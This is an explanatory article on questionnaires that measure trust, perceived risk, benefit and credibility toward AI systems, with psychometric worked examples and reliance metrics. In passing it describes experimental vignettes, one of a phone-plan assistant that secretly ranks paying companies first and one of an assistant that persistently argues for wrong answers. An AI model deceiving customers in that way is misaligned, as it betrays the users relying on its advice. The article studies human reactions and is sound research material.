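# Measuring trust, perceived risk, perceived benefit and credibility in people's reactions to AI systems, and the problem of correlated ratings

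## What do trust, perceived risk, perceived benefit and credibility mean?

Researchers usually study how people react to an AI system by asking them. Psychologists, human-factors engineers and communication scholars have written many questionnaires to do this. Four of the attributes they try to measure are trust in the system, the perceived risk of using it, the perceived benefit of using it, and the credibility of its output.

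*Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (Salehi, Ba and colleagues, 2023) analysed the answers of 146 US airport security officers who had tested a program called Facewise. For about half an hour, each officer compared pairs of face photographs, one from an identity document and one from the checkpoint, while Facewise recommended "same person" or "different person". Each officer then answered questions about trust, perceived risk, perceived benefit and credibility. The trust questions asked about the officer's general attitude to Facewise, for instance whether one can trust it or whether it looks deceptive. One question asked how risky it was to use Facewise for doing the task well, and another asked how beneficial it was. The credibility questions asked how accurate and believable the results on the screen appeared. The scales ran from 1 to 5 for risk and benefit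 and from 1 to 7 for trust and credibility.

### Trust and the risk it presupposes

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". AI researchers use this definition more than any other, according to Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*. It comes from a review of older work on autopilots, process controllers and similar machines.

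The main competing definition of trust comes from management research. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions. This willingness is based on an expectation that the other will do something that matters to the person trusting them, whether or not that person can monitor or control them.

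Both definitions involve risk. Uncertainty means that the officer does not know whether Facewise will get the next pair right, and vulnerability means that the officer loses something if it gets the pair wrong. Nobody needs to trust a program whose answer they already know, or one whose errors would do them no harm. Mayer and colleagues say that the need for trust arises only in a risky situation. Salehi and colleagues introduced some risk into their experiment by telling participants that the previous holder of the post had failed at the task and been put on probation, then demoted.

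This link does not mean that people who trust more will see less risk. A patient can trust a surgeon completely and know that the operation is dangerous. Whether trust rises or falls with perceived risk depends on what a researcher counts as perceived risk, and researchers use the term in different ways.

In defining perceived risk, Mayer and colleagues count only the gains and losses that have nothing to do with the particular person or thing one might trust. In their model, a person goes ahead if trust is greater than this risk and holds back if the risk is greater. They criticised other researchers for mixing an opinion of the trusted party into the measure of risk. Asking how risky it is to use this system also mixes the two. An officer who thinks Facewise makes mistakes will report that opinion in answers about both trust and risk.

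*Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) defines risk differently, as what a person expects to gain or lose without the AI system's help. In one of its examples, an accident blocks every lane of the motorway and a navigation system proposes a detour. The more risk a driver sees in staying on the usual road, the more willing they should be to take the detour. The perceived risk of using the system should have the opposite effect.

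Others treat risk as a part of trust. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) grouped questionnaire answers by how they correlate and found four dimensions of trust: affective trust, competence trust, benevolence and integrity, and perceived risk. Mayer and colleagues complained in 1995 that nobody agreed whether risk comes before trust, is trust, or follows from it, and researchers still disagree.

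### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

In everyday speech, "trust" can mean a belief about a machine, a feeling towards it or the act of using it. Lee and See separate these meanings using a framework from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour when circumstances allow.

Perceived trustworthiness is the officer's beliefs about the qualities of Facewise. For people, Mayer and colleagues name three such qualities: ability, benevolence (wanting to do the other person good) and integrity (keeping to acceptable principles). Lee and See use counterparts for machines, which are performance (what the system does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Trust is the attitude that grows out of these beliefs. Mayer and colleagues use "trust" for a willingness, which is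 an intention that follows from the attitude. Reliance is the behaviour that comes last, as when the officer first answers "different", sees that Facewise recommends "same", and switches.

Wisniewski and colleagues treat the attitude as part of perceived trustworthiness and use the word "trust" only for the intention. They are right that people asked "to what degree do you trust the AI?" mostly give their opinion of the machine. But one reason to keep the attitude separate from perceived trustworthiness is that people differ in their general readiness to trust, so two officers who think equally well of Facewise may still trust it to different degrees. Mayer and colleagues argue that, for this reason, beliefs about ability, benevolence and integrity leave much of the variation in trust unexplained.

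A system's actual trustworthiness does not depend on what anyone thinks of it. Facewise was right on roughly 60% of the difficult pairs and more than 95% of the easy ones, and the researchers did not tell the officers this in advance. Lee and See call the match between trust and capability "calibration". An officer who trusts Facewise equally on both sorts of pair is badly calibrated on at least one of them. A single trust score at the end of the session cannot show this, because it combines the two. Mayer and colleagues wanted every question about trust to be followed by "trust them to do what?" *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) says more generally that trust and trustworthiness both depend on the task and the context.

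People may not use a system they trust, and they may rely more on a source they trust less. Lee and See mention operators who trust a machine and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on. In interviews reported in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more than AI systems but turned to the AI more often because asking a person could be embarrassing. Designers usually aim for appropriate reliance, which *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) argues is the right goal for systems that explain their outputs. A higher average trust score is not an improvement if the system does not deserve that trust.

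Terminology is still inconsistent. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) distinguishes perceived, demonstrated and actual trust, and uses "actual trust" for what most others call trustworthiness. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) sets out the philosophical objection that genuine trust may require a partner with goodwill and obligations, in which case people can only rely on a machine, not trust it. Mayer and colleagues limited their definition of trust to parties that seem to act with a will of their own. They wrote that a farmer who plants a crop does not trust the weather but takes a risk on it. Researchers can use Lee and See's wider definition without settling whether people can genuinely trust a machine, though some respondents may still find it odd to trust software.

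### The risk and benefit of using a system for a task

Perceived risk, as Salehi and colleagues measured it, is a person's judgement of how risky it is to use a given system to do a given task well. Perceived benefit is their judgement of how much using it helps. A person can judge a system to be both very risky and very helpful. Facewise, for example, might spare the officer many doubtful decisions but occasionally accept an impostor. The two judgements therefore have separate questions, even though people who rate one high often rate the other low.

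A person's opinion about AI in society is different from their judgment of a particular tool used for a particular task. Salehi and colleagues mention a series of wrongful arrests in the United States that resulted from police relying on biased face recognition. An officer who has read about those arrests may consider the technology a public danger and still find Facewise safe and useful at a checkpoint where a human makes the final decision, while another officer may be enthusiastic about AI and find Facewise useless. Opinions about AI in society cover harms to strangers, jobs and privacy, and people can hold them without having used an AI system. A survey question about whether AI will do more good than harm therefore cannot replace a question about the tool and the task, and averages from the two should not be compared.

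### The credibility of a message and of its source

Credibility is a term from communication research. *Believing in Credibility Measures* (Hanimann, Heimann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 259 scales from nearly seventy years of media research. It distinguishes credibility, a judgement made on the spot about a piece of communication, from trust, an attitude based on earlier experience.

Source credibility concerns the speaker. Its classic components, from the early 1950s, are expertise (the source can make valid statements) and trustworthiness (the source is honest). Message credibility concerns the content. Appelman and Sundar, in *Measuring message credibility* (2016), found that three adjectives are enough to measure it for news: accurate, authentic and believable. Wording alone can shift this judgement. In an experiment in *Lost Before Translation* (2026), people read texts about artificial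 sweeteners in the original and in a version that had passed through a long chain of AI systems. They rated the passed-along version half a point to a full point more credible on a 7-point scale, whether the original was cautious or assertive. Their trust was also higher.

A researcher can vary a newspaper article's byline and its text separately. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) describes tests that separated source from content in this way, with language models as the judges. The competing facts were equally plausible, so only the sources differed.

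It is harder to separate the two when the source is the machine under study. The officer knows Facewise almost entirely through its recommendations, so the officer's opinion of the source comes largely from opinions of its messages. Output that looks accurate is also what Lee and See call performance, one of the grounds of trust. A second program in the same study, READIT, summarised news documents for intelligence analysts, and the source there could be the newspaper, the program or whoever built the program. Hanimann and colleagues describe the same confusion for online news, where readers may take the source to be the website, the medium or the writer. Questionnaires do little to separate the two, since the most common item in the credibility scales Hanimann and colleagues reviewed, with 123 appearances, was "trustworthy".

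### The statistical terms

A construct is a psychological attribute that nobody can observe directly, such as trust. If an officer circles 5 out of 7 next to "I can trust the system", the 5 is an indirect sign of the officer's trust. Each question or statement is an item, and a scale is a set of items that yields one score. An officer who answers 6, 5 and 4 to three credibility items has a scale score of 5, the average. Negative items need to be reversed before averaging. If answers run from 1 to 7, each negative item's answer is subtracted from 8, so a 2 for "the system looks deceptive" becomes a 6.

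A correlation, written *r*, expresses how closely two scores follow a straight line across people. It runs from −1 through 0 to +1. Here are five invented officers:

| Officer | Trust | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 5 |
| D | 5 | 4 |
| E | 6 | 6 |

Both columns average 4. Multiplying each officer's difference from the trust average by their difference from the credibility average gives products that add up to 8. The squared differences add up to 10 in each column, so *r* is 8 divided by the square root of 10 × 10, or 0.8.

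Squaring the correlation gives *r*², the share of variance (the spread of scores around their average) that two ratings have in common. If trust and credibility correlate at 0.8, a straight-line prediction from trust scores accounts for 64% of the variance in credibility scores, because 0.8² = 0.64. Squaring removes the sign, so a correlation of −0.5 between trust and risk would mean 25% shared variance. Salehi and colleagues also had the officers rate Facewise on the Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST), a nine-criterion checklist for AI systems. MAST totals and scores on one trust questionnaire shared 31% of their variance, a correlation of about 0.56.

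Reliability is the share of a score's variance that is not random error. At a reliability of 0.90, a tenth of the differences between officers' scores is noise. Researchers mostly estimate it with Cronbach's alpha, which rests on how well the items agree with one another. For *k* items with an average correlation of *r̄* (and equal variances), the formula is

α = *k r̄* / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r̄*).

With *r̄* = 0.5, three items give 0.75 and twelve give 0.92, although the twelve correlate no more strongly with each other on average than the three do. Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, warn about this effect of length and prefer omega, an estimate that does not assume every item reflects the construct equally strongly. Neither estimate proves that a scale measures the right thing, because twelve questions that all measured a general liking for gadgets would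 also score very well.

A regression predicts one score from others. Suppose that an officer's willingness to use Facewise again equals 1 + 0.5 × trust + 0.2 × credibility. The 0.5 is the coefficient of trust "holding the others constant", which means that if two officers have the same credibility score and one is a point higher on trust, that officer should be half a point more willing. Without credibility in the equation, the coefficient of trust rises to 0.66 for the five officers in the table, because each extra point of trust comes with, on average, 0.8 of a point of credibility (0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.66). But no two of those five officers have the same credibility score, so the regression estimates the 0.5 from the overall pattern of scores, not from a direct comparison of two such officers.

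### The problem of correlated ratings

Real data on the four ratings have the same difficulty on a larger scale. Officers who trust Facewise also tend to find it credible, beneficial and not very risky, so few officers differ in trust but give similar answers on the other three ratings. This makes the separate effect of trust hard to estimate, and any answer about which rating explains an officer's verdict on the system, or the decision to rely on it, may be unstable. The question may also have no good answer, because the four sets of items may partly measure one general opinion. Salehi and colleagues judged their ratings too highly correlated to use together in a regression, and combined them into principal components, which are weighted sums of the original scores. Whether the correlations required that step, and what the combined scores can show about trust, risk, benefit or credibility,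 depends on what the questionnaires measure and on how well regression works with correlated ratings.

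## Which questionnaires are used, and how well have they been tested?

Scharowski and colleagues cite a review in which 89% of publications on trust in AI measured it with a questionnaire, while only 6% of papers on human-AI interaction measured distrust. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, cite a count of 30 trust scales, besides many single questions that researchers wrote for one study and never used again. In a University of Padua thesis, *Trust Measurement in Human-Technology Interaction*, Akyurt (2026) reviewed 63 studies from 2023 to 2026 and sorted 263 trust items by whether they concern performance, benevolence, integrity or trust overall. Researchers measure perceived risk much less carefully. Scharowski and colleagues found no suitable questionnaire for it, so they used a single slider from 0 to 100.

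### The main questionnaires

The Jian scale is by far the most common questionnaire. Jian, Bisantz and Drury published it in 2000. Respondents rate 12 statements about a system from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The first five are negative and concern deception, underhanded behaviour, wariness, harmful outcomes, and suspicion of the system's intent, action or output. The other seven are positive and concern confidence in the system, the security it provides, its integrity, dependability and reliability, and whether the respondent can trust it and is familiar with it.

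Jian and colleagues built the scale by asking people how closely various words relate to trust and distrust, grouping the words statistically, and turning the groups into statements. The work scores 6 out of 13 in George Mason University's HRI Scale Database, a collection of questionnaires for research on human-robot interaction. The database's reviewers note that the original paper doesn't define trust, estimate the scale's reliability or test its validity, and they doubt that anyone tested the finished statements before publication.

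In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, Chancey, Bliss and colleagues (2017) adapted 15 items from an older questionnaire to fit Lee and See's three grounds of trust. The items cover performance (whether the system works reliably), process (whether the user understands how it behaves) and purpose (whether the user would have faith in its advice when unsure).

The S-TIAS consists of three items from the 12-item Jian scale. McGrath and colleagues made it for studies that measure trust repeatedly during a task, where answering all 12 items each time would interrupt people too much.

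Two newer questionnaires are more specialised. In *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) wrote ten items about one piece of health advice, some on what people expect from it and some on how they feel about it. In *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*, Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues present the PT-LLM-8, which measures perceived trustworthiness rather than trust. People use it to judge the language model they use most on truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, transparency, accountability and compliance with laws.

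The usual questions about risk and benefit come from a questionnaire on risky behaviour by Weber, Blais and Betz (2002). People rated how risky and how beneficial 40 activities seemed, such as betting a day's income on horse races. Each score combined ratings of several activities of the same type. Salehi and colleagues used the same form of question but asked it once, about one system. To measure credibility, researchers often use Appelman and Sundar's three adjectives.

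| Questionnaire | Items and answers | Example | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jian scale | 12, from 1 to 7 | "The system is dependable" | One average after reversing five items, or separate averages for trust and distrust |
| Chancey and colleagues' scale | 15, from 1 to 7 in Salehi and colleagues' study | Whether the system performs reliably | Averages for performance, process and purpose, or one overall |
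| S-TIAS | 3, from 1 to 7 | "I am confident in the AI assistant" | One average |
| TAIGHA | 10, from 1 to 5 | "I feel positive about relying on the AI's advice" | Separate averages for trust and distrust |
| PT-LLM-8 | 8, one for each quality | How well the model protects privacy | One overall score, with single items for detail |
| Risk and benefit questions | 1 each, from 1 to 5 | How risky it is to use the system for the task | The answer is the score |
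| Message credibility scale | 3, from 1 to 7 | How well "believable" describes the content | One average |

Some items in the trust questionnaires are about risk, benefit or credibility. On the Jian scale, agreeing that the system's action will have a harmful outcome lowers a person's trust score, but this is a judgement of risk. In TAIGHA, one trust item is that the advice should lead to better health, which is a benefit, and one distrust item is that following it could pose health risks. The PT-LLM-8 includes truthfulness, which is close to Appelman and Sundar's "accurate". The Human-AI Trust Scale in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* has a group of items on perceived risk. When a researcher uses one of these scales with a separate question about risk or benefit, part of the correlation between the two comes from asking nearly the same thing twice.

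### Twelve questions for trust and one for risk

A trust score typically averages a dozen answers, whereas perceived risk and perceived benefit typically get one question each. Averaging cancels out part of the random error, so a respondent who misreads one of 12 trust items changes the average only slightly. When there is only one question about risk, misreading it makes the whole risk score wrong.

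The formula for alpha can be used to estimate how much reliability a scale loses when it has fewer items. In the first two studies by McGrath and colleagues, alpha for the 12 Jian items was 0.94, which implies an average correlation of about 0.57 between items. For one item (*k* = 1), the formula reduces to that average correlation, so a single typical Jian item would have a reliability of about 0.57. Random error would make up 43% of the variance in its scores, compared with 6% for the full scale. Three such items together would have a reliability of 0.80.

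Alpha measures how consistently people answer several related items, so researchers can't calculate it for a single question about risk. To estimate that question's reliability, they would have to ask it twice, some time apart, or add similar questions. It may be more reliable than a typical Jian item, since "how risky is it?" is more concrete than "does the system have integrity?". But when researchers report an alpha for trust and nothing for risk, readers can't tell how reliable the risk ratings are.

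Low reliability also makes correlations look weaker than they are. The expected correlation between two scores is the correlation between the constructs multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If trust and perceived risk really correlate at −0.8, and their scores have reliabilities of 0.94 and 0.57, the expected correlation between the scores is −0.8 × √(0.94 × 0.57), or about −0.59. If both reliabilities were 0.94, it would be about −0.75. Someone comparing these figures might conclude that people separate trust from risk better than from credibility, when the only difference is the number of questions.

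Large opinion surveys also use single statements. For its 2025 AI Monitor, the polling company Ipsos asked roughly 23,000 adults in 30 countries whether they trust AI not to discriminate against any group of people, and whether they trust that companies using AI will protect their personal data. Respondents also rated their agreement that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, which combines risk and benefit in one answer. Random error has little effect on a national average because it cancels out across thousands of people. The bigger problem is that the statements are about AI in general, not about a particular tool and task.

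### Tests of the Jian scale with AI systems

For most of the Jian scale's history, researchers used it without checking whether its 12 items measure one thing. The usual check is a confirmatory factor analysis. The researcher specifies a model of which items depend on which common factor, and a program estimates how strongly each item depends on its factor (the item's loading). The program then uses the loadings to calculate how the items should correlate if the model is right, and compares these correlations with the observed ones. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the model fits than one in which no items are correlated, with 1 as the best value. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) and the standardised root mean square residual (SRMR) measure the mismatch between the model and the data, so lower values are better.

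Scharowski and colleagues ran the largest test so far with AI. They showed 1,485 Americans two short videos each, one of a chatbot and one of an automated vehicle, with one system behaving well and the other badly. The good chatbot answered simple questions correctly (a mouse is smaller than an elephant), and the bad one claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000. The good vehicle drove safely through a city, and the bad one seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing. Participants filled in the Jian scale after each video, producing 2,970 completed questionnaires.

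| | Usual cut-off | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFI | at least 0.95 | 0.887 | 0.952 |
| RMSEA | below 0.06 | 0.157 | 0.103 |
| SRMR | at most 0.08 | 0.085 | 0.051 |

The one-factor model, which treats all 12 items as signs of trust, meets none of the cut-offs for good fit. The fit is much better when the five negative items are put on a second factor, which Scharowski and colleagues call distrust. But the RMSEA is still well above the cut-off, so the items correlate in ways that two factors do not fully explain. Near-synonyms such as "dependable" and "reliable" may be part of the reason.

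Both halves of the scale were reliable, with an alpha of 0.94 for the positive items and 0.88 for the negative ones. The weakest item was "I am familiar with the system", with a loading of 0.49, while the items on confidence, dependability, reliability and trust all loaded at about 0.95. McGrath and colleagues also found that familiarity had the lowest correlation with the rest of the scale. This makes sense, as people can know a system very well and distrust it for that reason.

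McGrath and colleagues used short written stories instead of videos. In their first study, 270 Americans read about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant for choosing a phone plan or an app for medical diagnosis, which had performed either well or badly. In the bad version, the phone assistant recommended a plan with poor reception and too little data, which the customer had to keep for six months. The second study had another 270 participants, replaced the medical app with a flight-booking app, and varied honesty instead of performance. The dishonest phone assistant listed paying companies' plans first without telling the customer.

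The good systems got much higher trust scores than the bad ones. The difference was 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations in the first study and 1.5 to 2.5 in the second (this measure is called Cohen's *d*, and researchers usually count 0.8 as large). These results are reassuring, but the test was easy. Almost any sensible question would separate an assistant that cheats its customers from one that does not. The single risk slider used by Scharowski and colleagues also separated good systems from bad ones, and a question about general liking probably would have too. The large differences therefore show that scores on the Jian scale depend on how a system behaves, but they don't show that the scale measures trust in particular or that it can detect smaller differences between two competent systems.

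McGrath and colleagues also tested whether the scores correlate with a general readiness to trust machines. The correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.67 among people who had read about good systems. Among those who had read about bad ones, it was weaker in nearly every comparison and sometimes close to zero. People may rely on their general attitude to machines unless they know of a specific failure. In most comparisons, readiness to trust other people had little relation to trust in the AI systems.

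### How three items came to replace twelve

To make the S-TIAS, McGrath and colleagues compared the 12 items on four statistics. Three describe how well an item agrees with the rest of the scale, and the fourth is the item's correlation with people's intention to use the system. The items on confidence, reliability and trust did best most often, and the S-TIAS includes none of the items on honesty or integrity.

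In two further studies, with 182 and 180 participants, half answered the full scale and half the S-TIAS. In the study that compared good and bad performance, ratings of the two assistants differed by 2.1 standard deviations on the S-TIAS and 1.6 on the full scale. Both versions predicted the intention to use the assistant about equally well. S-TIAS scores also differed between an honest and a dishonest assistant, although the scale has no item on honesty.

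These results make the S-TIAS a good choice when time is short, but two of them are less impressive than they look. It predicts intentions partly because McGrath and colleagues selected items that correlated with intentions. Its alpha of 0.97 is also almost too high. With only three items, it implies an average correlation of about 0.92 between them, so people are practically answering the same question three times, which reduces random error but does not broaden what the score covers. The sensitivity to dishonesty also has two possible explanations. Learning of a hidden sponsorship may make people think the assistant is less reliable, or it may lower their overall opinion of the product, so that they would rate any favourable statement about it lower.

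### Tests of the newer questionnaires

Kopka and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to generate 60 candidate items for the TAIGHA questionnaire from definitions of trust and distrust. Software removed items that were too similar or did not group consistently, leaving 28. Ten experts judged these for relevance and kept ten items, which 30 laypeople then rated for clarity. The experts rejected several items that had passed the automatic checks, so the software could not replace human judgement of what the items mean.

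In the main test, 385 British adults read a description of a patient's symptoms and decided whether to seek emergency care, see a doctor or wait. They then read advice from an AI model, decided again and filled in the questionnaires. Alpha was 0.94 for the trust items and 0.93 for the distrust items. A two-factor model fitted well (CFI 0.98, RMSEA 0.07) and better than a one-factor model. As one would hope, scores were only weakly related to reading flow, confidence in one's own abilities and mental effort. Average answers to the trust items were between 3.55 and 3.78 out of 5, which leaves limited room to distinguish people with very high trust.

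The TAIGHA trust score correlated at 0.67 with the Jian scale, so the two trust questionnaires share only 45% of their variance. Kopka and colleagues count this correlation as evidence that TAIGHA measures something related to the older scale without duplicating it. Both questionnaires are highly reliable, so random error explains little of the variance they don't share. Their different subjects explain more, since TAIGHA items are about following one piece of advice, while Jian items are about the qualities of a system. Kopka and colleagues argue that most of the Jian scale measures perceived trustworthiness, and that people who have read one piece of health advice cannot meaningfully say whether the system behaves in an underhanded manner. Their argument is reasonable, though the Jian scale also contains statements about the respondent's own attitude, such as being confident or wary. TAIGHA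 was somewhat better than the Jian scale at predicting who changed their decision to match the AI's advice.

Yankouskaya and colleagues tested the PT-LLM-8 on 752 British users of language models, with an average age of 29. Alpha was 0.90, and one factor was enough for all eight items. A single factor is convenient for scoring but odd given that the items cover separate matters, such as whether a model tells the truth and whether its maker complies with the law. A model can score high on one and low on the other in technical tests. Users can check some of the model's answers but have almost no way of checking legal compliance, so many probably infer it from their general impression.

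The scale in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* had the largest samples among the newer scales. The paper used answers from 1,546 people in China and the United States to find the scale's four groups of items, and answers from another 1,426 to confirm them. Confirming the groups on new data is good practice because a grouping that fits one sample by chance is unlikely to fit another.

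### Is distrust more than a lack of trust?

Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single dimension after finding correlations of −0.95 and −0.96 between the two in people's ratings of words. But people can agree that the words are opposites and still feel both trust and distrust towards a machine. When Scharowski and colleagues asked about actual systems, the correlation was weaker, at −0.70.

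Even that figure overstates how closely trust and distrust are related in a typical study, where everyone uses the same system. It combines people who watched good systems with people who watched bad ones, and the good systems received higher trust and lower distrust ratings. The averages and standard deviations that Scharowski and colleagues report imply a correlation of only about −0.46 among people who watched the same video. The correlation is weaker partly because of the scale's lower limit, since many viewers of the bad systems gave nearly the lowest trust ratings possible.

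Scharowski and colleagues conclude that distrust is probably a separate construct from trust. They draw on older theories in which trust comes with hope and confidence, and distrust with fear and suspicion. Someone who has never used a chatbot may feel neither, while someone who has used one a lot may trust it to write poems but distrust it to find scientific literature. A single combined score hides such differences. If a newcomer answers 2 to every item on the Jian scale and an experienced user answers 6, their averages are 3.7 and 4.3 after the five negative items are reversed. Both averages are near the middle of the scale, although the newcomer has little trust or distrust and the experienced user has a lot of both.

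The newcomer is a better argument for a second construct alongside trust than the experienced user is. The experienced user trusts a chatbot with poems and distrusts it with references, but these are attitudes to two different tasks, so a separate trust score for each task would be enough to describe this user.

The two factors may instead come from the wording. In the Jian scale, every distrust item is worded negatively and every trust item positively, so it is impossible to tell whether the items group by meaning or by tone. People may overlook a negative word or be reluctant to give harsh ratings. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this and mention that questionnaires on usability and on the look of websites have produced such artificial factors. They reply that no theory predicted two factors in those cases, whereas one does here. But the wording could produce the same two factors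 even if that theory were false, so finding them gives it little support.

Scharowski and colleagues' best evidence comes from comparing the trust and distrust scores with people's feelings while watching. Trust correlated at 0.41 with positive feelings, such as interest or enthusiasm. If distrust were simply the opposite of trust, its correlation with the same feelings should be about −0.41, but it was −0.17. Negative feelings correlated at 0.46 with distrust and only −0.32 with trust. This pattern suggests two constructs with different emotional roots, but it could also arise if some people tend to choose high numbers and others low ones, whatever the question. That habit pushes all four correlations upwards. For example, it could turn 0.29 into 0.41 and −0.29 into −0.17. The differences in strength for both positive and negative feelings are in the direction that the habit would produce.

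TAIGHA does not settle whether trust and distrust are separate constructs either, because it has the same design. One trust item is about feeling comfortable following the AI's advice, and one distrust item is about feeling uncomfortable following it. It is hard to see how these could belong to different constructs. The two factors correlated at −0.84, and the plain scores at −0.79. TAIGHA's trust half is therefore more closely related to its distrust half than to the Jian scale. In their preprint, Kopka and colleagues (2025) called trust and distrust "orthogonal", meaning uncorrelated. In the published version, they call them separate but related.

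McGrath and colleagues also found two factors, but interpret them more cautiously than Scharowski and colleagues do. They say that the two factors may be an artefact of the negative items, or that both may belong to a broader trust factor. They recommend the full scale as a measure of trust because its alpha is high. This is a weak reason, because a scale with two strongly correlated factors can also have a high alpha. The figures that Scharowski and colleagues report for the two halves imply an alpha of about 0.94 for all 12 items, in the same data in which the one-factor model failed.

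A better test would separate an item's meaning from its positive or negative wording. "I double-check everything the system tells me" expresses distrust without a negative word, while "I find it hard to rely on the system" is a negatively worded statement about trust. If items like the first grouped with suspicion and items like the second with confidence, Scharowski and colleagues would be right. None of these studies included such items. Scharowski and colleagues' advice to average the five negative and seven positive items separately is sensible whoever is right, since a researcher can combine two scores later but can't recover them from a single published average.

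The negative items may also make systems look better than people think they are. Kopka and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, *Positive Bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, which found that the Jian scale tends to produce overly positive answers. The third study by McGrath and colleagues suggests one way this could happen. The full scale and the S-TIAS gave similar averages for the assistant that performed well (5.05 and 5.22), but the full scale gave a higher average for the one that performed badly (3.45, compared with 2.66 on the S-TIAS). The bad assistant was incompetent but not dishonest, so customers could reasonably deny that it was deceptive or underhanded, and each denial counts as trust when the negative items are reverse-scored.

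### Replacing "the system" with "the AI"

The Jian scale dates from a time when automation mostly meant alarms and control systems, so researchers often change its wording. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications alter the questionnaires they use. Gutzwiller, Yousefi and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification of the "Trust in Automated Systems Scale"*, warn that altering parts of a validated questionnaire can easily undermine it.

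The most common change to these questionnaires is to replace "the system" with a term that mentions AI. Scharowski and colleagues used "the AI" in every item, and the S-TIAS refers to "the AI assistant". Earlier research that Scharowski and colleagues cite found that people judge the same technology differently depending on whether they read "AI", "algorithm" or "computer program". The new word can also change what people are rating. At an airport checkpoint, "the system" might include the camera, the software and the officer who makes the final decision, while "the AI" is only the software. People with strong views on AI in general may also let those views affect their answers about one tool.

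Scharowski and colleagues therefore validated the reworded scale, not the original, and their results do not show that the two are interchangeable. To test this, a researcher would show all participants the same video, give each version of the scale to a random half of them, and compare the averages and the loadings. The choice of word matters less within a single study, because everyone answers the same version. It matters when someone compares an average for "the AI" with an older average for "the system", since part of the difference may come from the label.

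Leaving out items causes a similar problem. A researcher who studies trust and perceived risk together has a good reason to drop the Jian item on harmful outcomes, because the item would inflate the correlation between the two scores. But averages from the shortened scale would no longer be comparable with those from the full one.

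## Do people's ratings match what they do with an AI system?

People who report more trust in an AI system tend to rely on it more, but in most studies the relationship is weak. Reliance also depends on the difficulty of the task, the time available, the effort of checking and people's confidence in their own judgement. An officer with a long queue at the checkpoint may accept Facewise's recommendations without trusting them much, while another may trust Facewise completely but ignore it because the two photographs obviously show the same man.

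A hard task can make people rely on automation more while trusting it less. *Transparent systems, opaque results* explains that people may depend more on automation when they find a task hard, sometimes even when they would do better alone. But automation also tends to make more mistakes on hard cases, and people who notice the mistakes may trust it less and use it less.

People don't always think checking advice is worth the effort. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, they are less likely to over-rely on AI when a mistake would have consequences for them, as in an email to their boss, than when they are judging the mood of a tweet. Sometimes they have nobody else to ask, like the students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* who were stuck at two in the morning.

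Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found a large gap between opinion and behaviour. In their first experiment, 123 students discussed five reasoning questions with an AI assistant and learned the correct answer after each one. For 37 of the students, the assistant argued for the wrong answer to each of the first four questions. These students still adopted its answer to the fifth question 61% of the time, but at the end they rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7.

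Participants had been very unsure about that question, and the researchers estimated that chance alone would have produced about 40%. In a later experiment, the last question was one that participants had answered correctly and with great confidence, and an assistant with the same bad record persuaded only 21% of them.

### How researchers measure reliance

In 20 of the 22 experiments in the review, people answered a question, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. Without the first answer, nobody can tell whether the advice had any effect.

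*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) used this design with 223 dermatologists. Each dermatologist rated 24 pictures of skin lesions from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), then saw the AI's rating and could revise their own. The AI's rating was wrong for five of the pictures.

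When answers are numbers, researchers often calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

Suppose a dermatologist first rates a lesion at 40, the AI rates it at 80, and the dermatologist then changes their rating to 50. The weight of advice is (50 − 40) / (80 − 40), or 0.25, because the dermatologist moved a quarter of the way toward the AI's rating. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, 1 means they adopted it fully, and a negative weight means they moved away from it.

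The formula works badly when the first answer is already close to the advice. A dermatologist who goes from 78 to 83 after seeing advice of 80 gets a weight of 2.5. Küper and colleagues capped weights at 1, so they would count this small adjustment as full adoption. If the first answer equals the advice, the weight is undefined.

When answers are either right or wrong, researchers count cases instead. The results in this table come from the figures Küper and colleagues report.

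| Measure | Calculation | Dermatologists' result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Share of final answers that match the advice | 70% when the advice was right |
| Switching | Share of initial disagreements in which the person ends up with the AI's answer | 11% (221 of 1,953) |
| Relative AI reliance | Share of wrong first answers that the person corrects after right advice | 10% (139 of 1,384) |
| Relative self-reliance | Share of right first answers that the person keeps despite wrong advice | 86% (487 of 569) |
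| Weight of advice | Movement towards the advice divided by the initial distance from it | About 0.1 on average |

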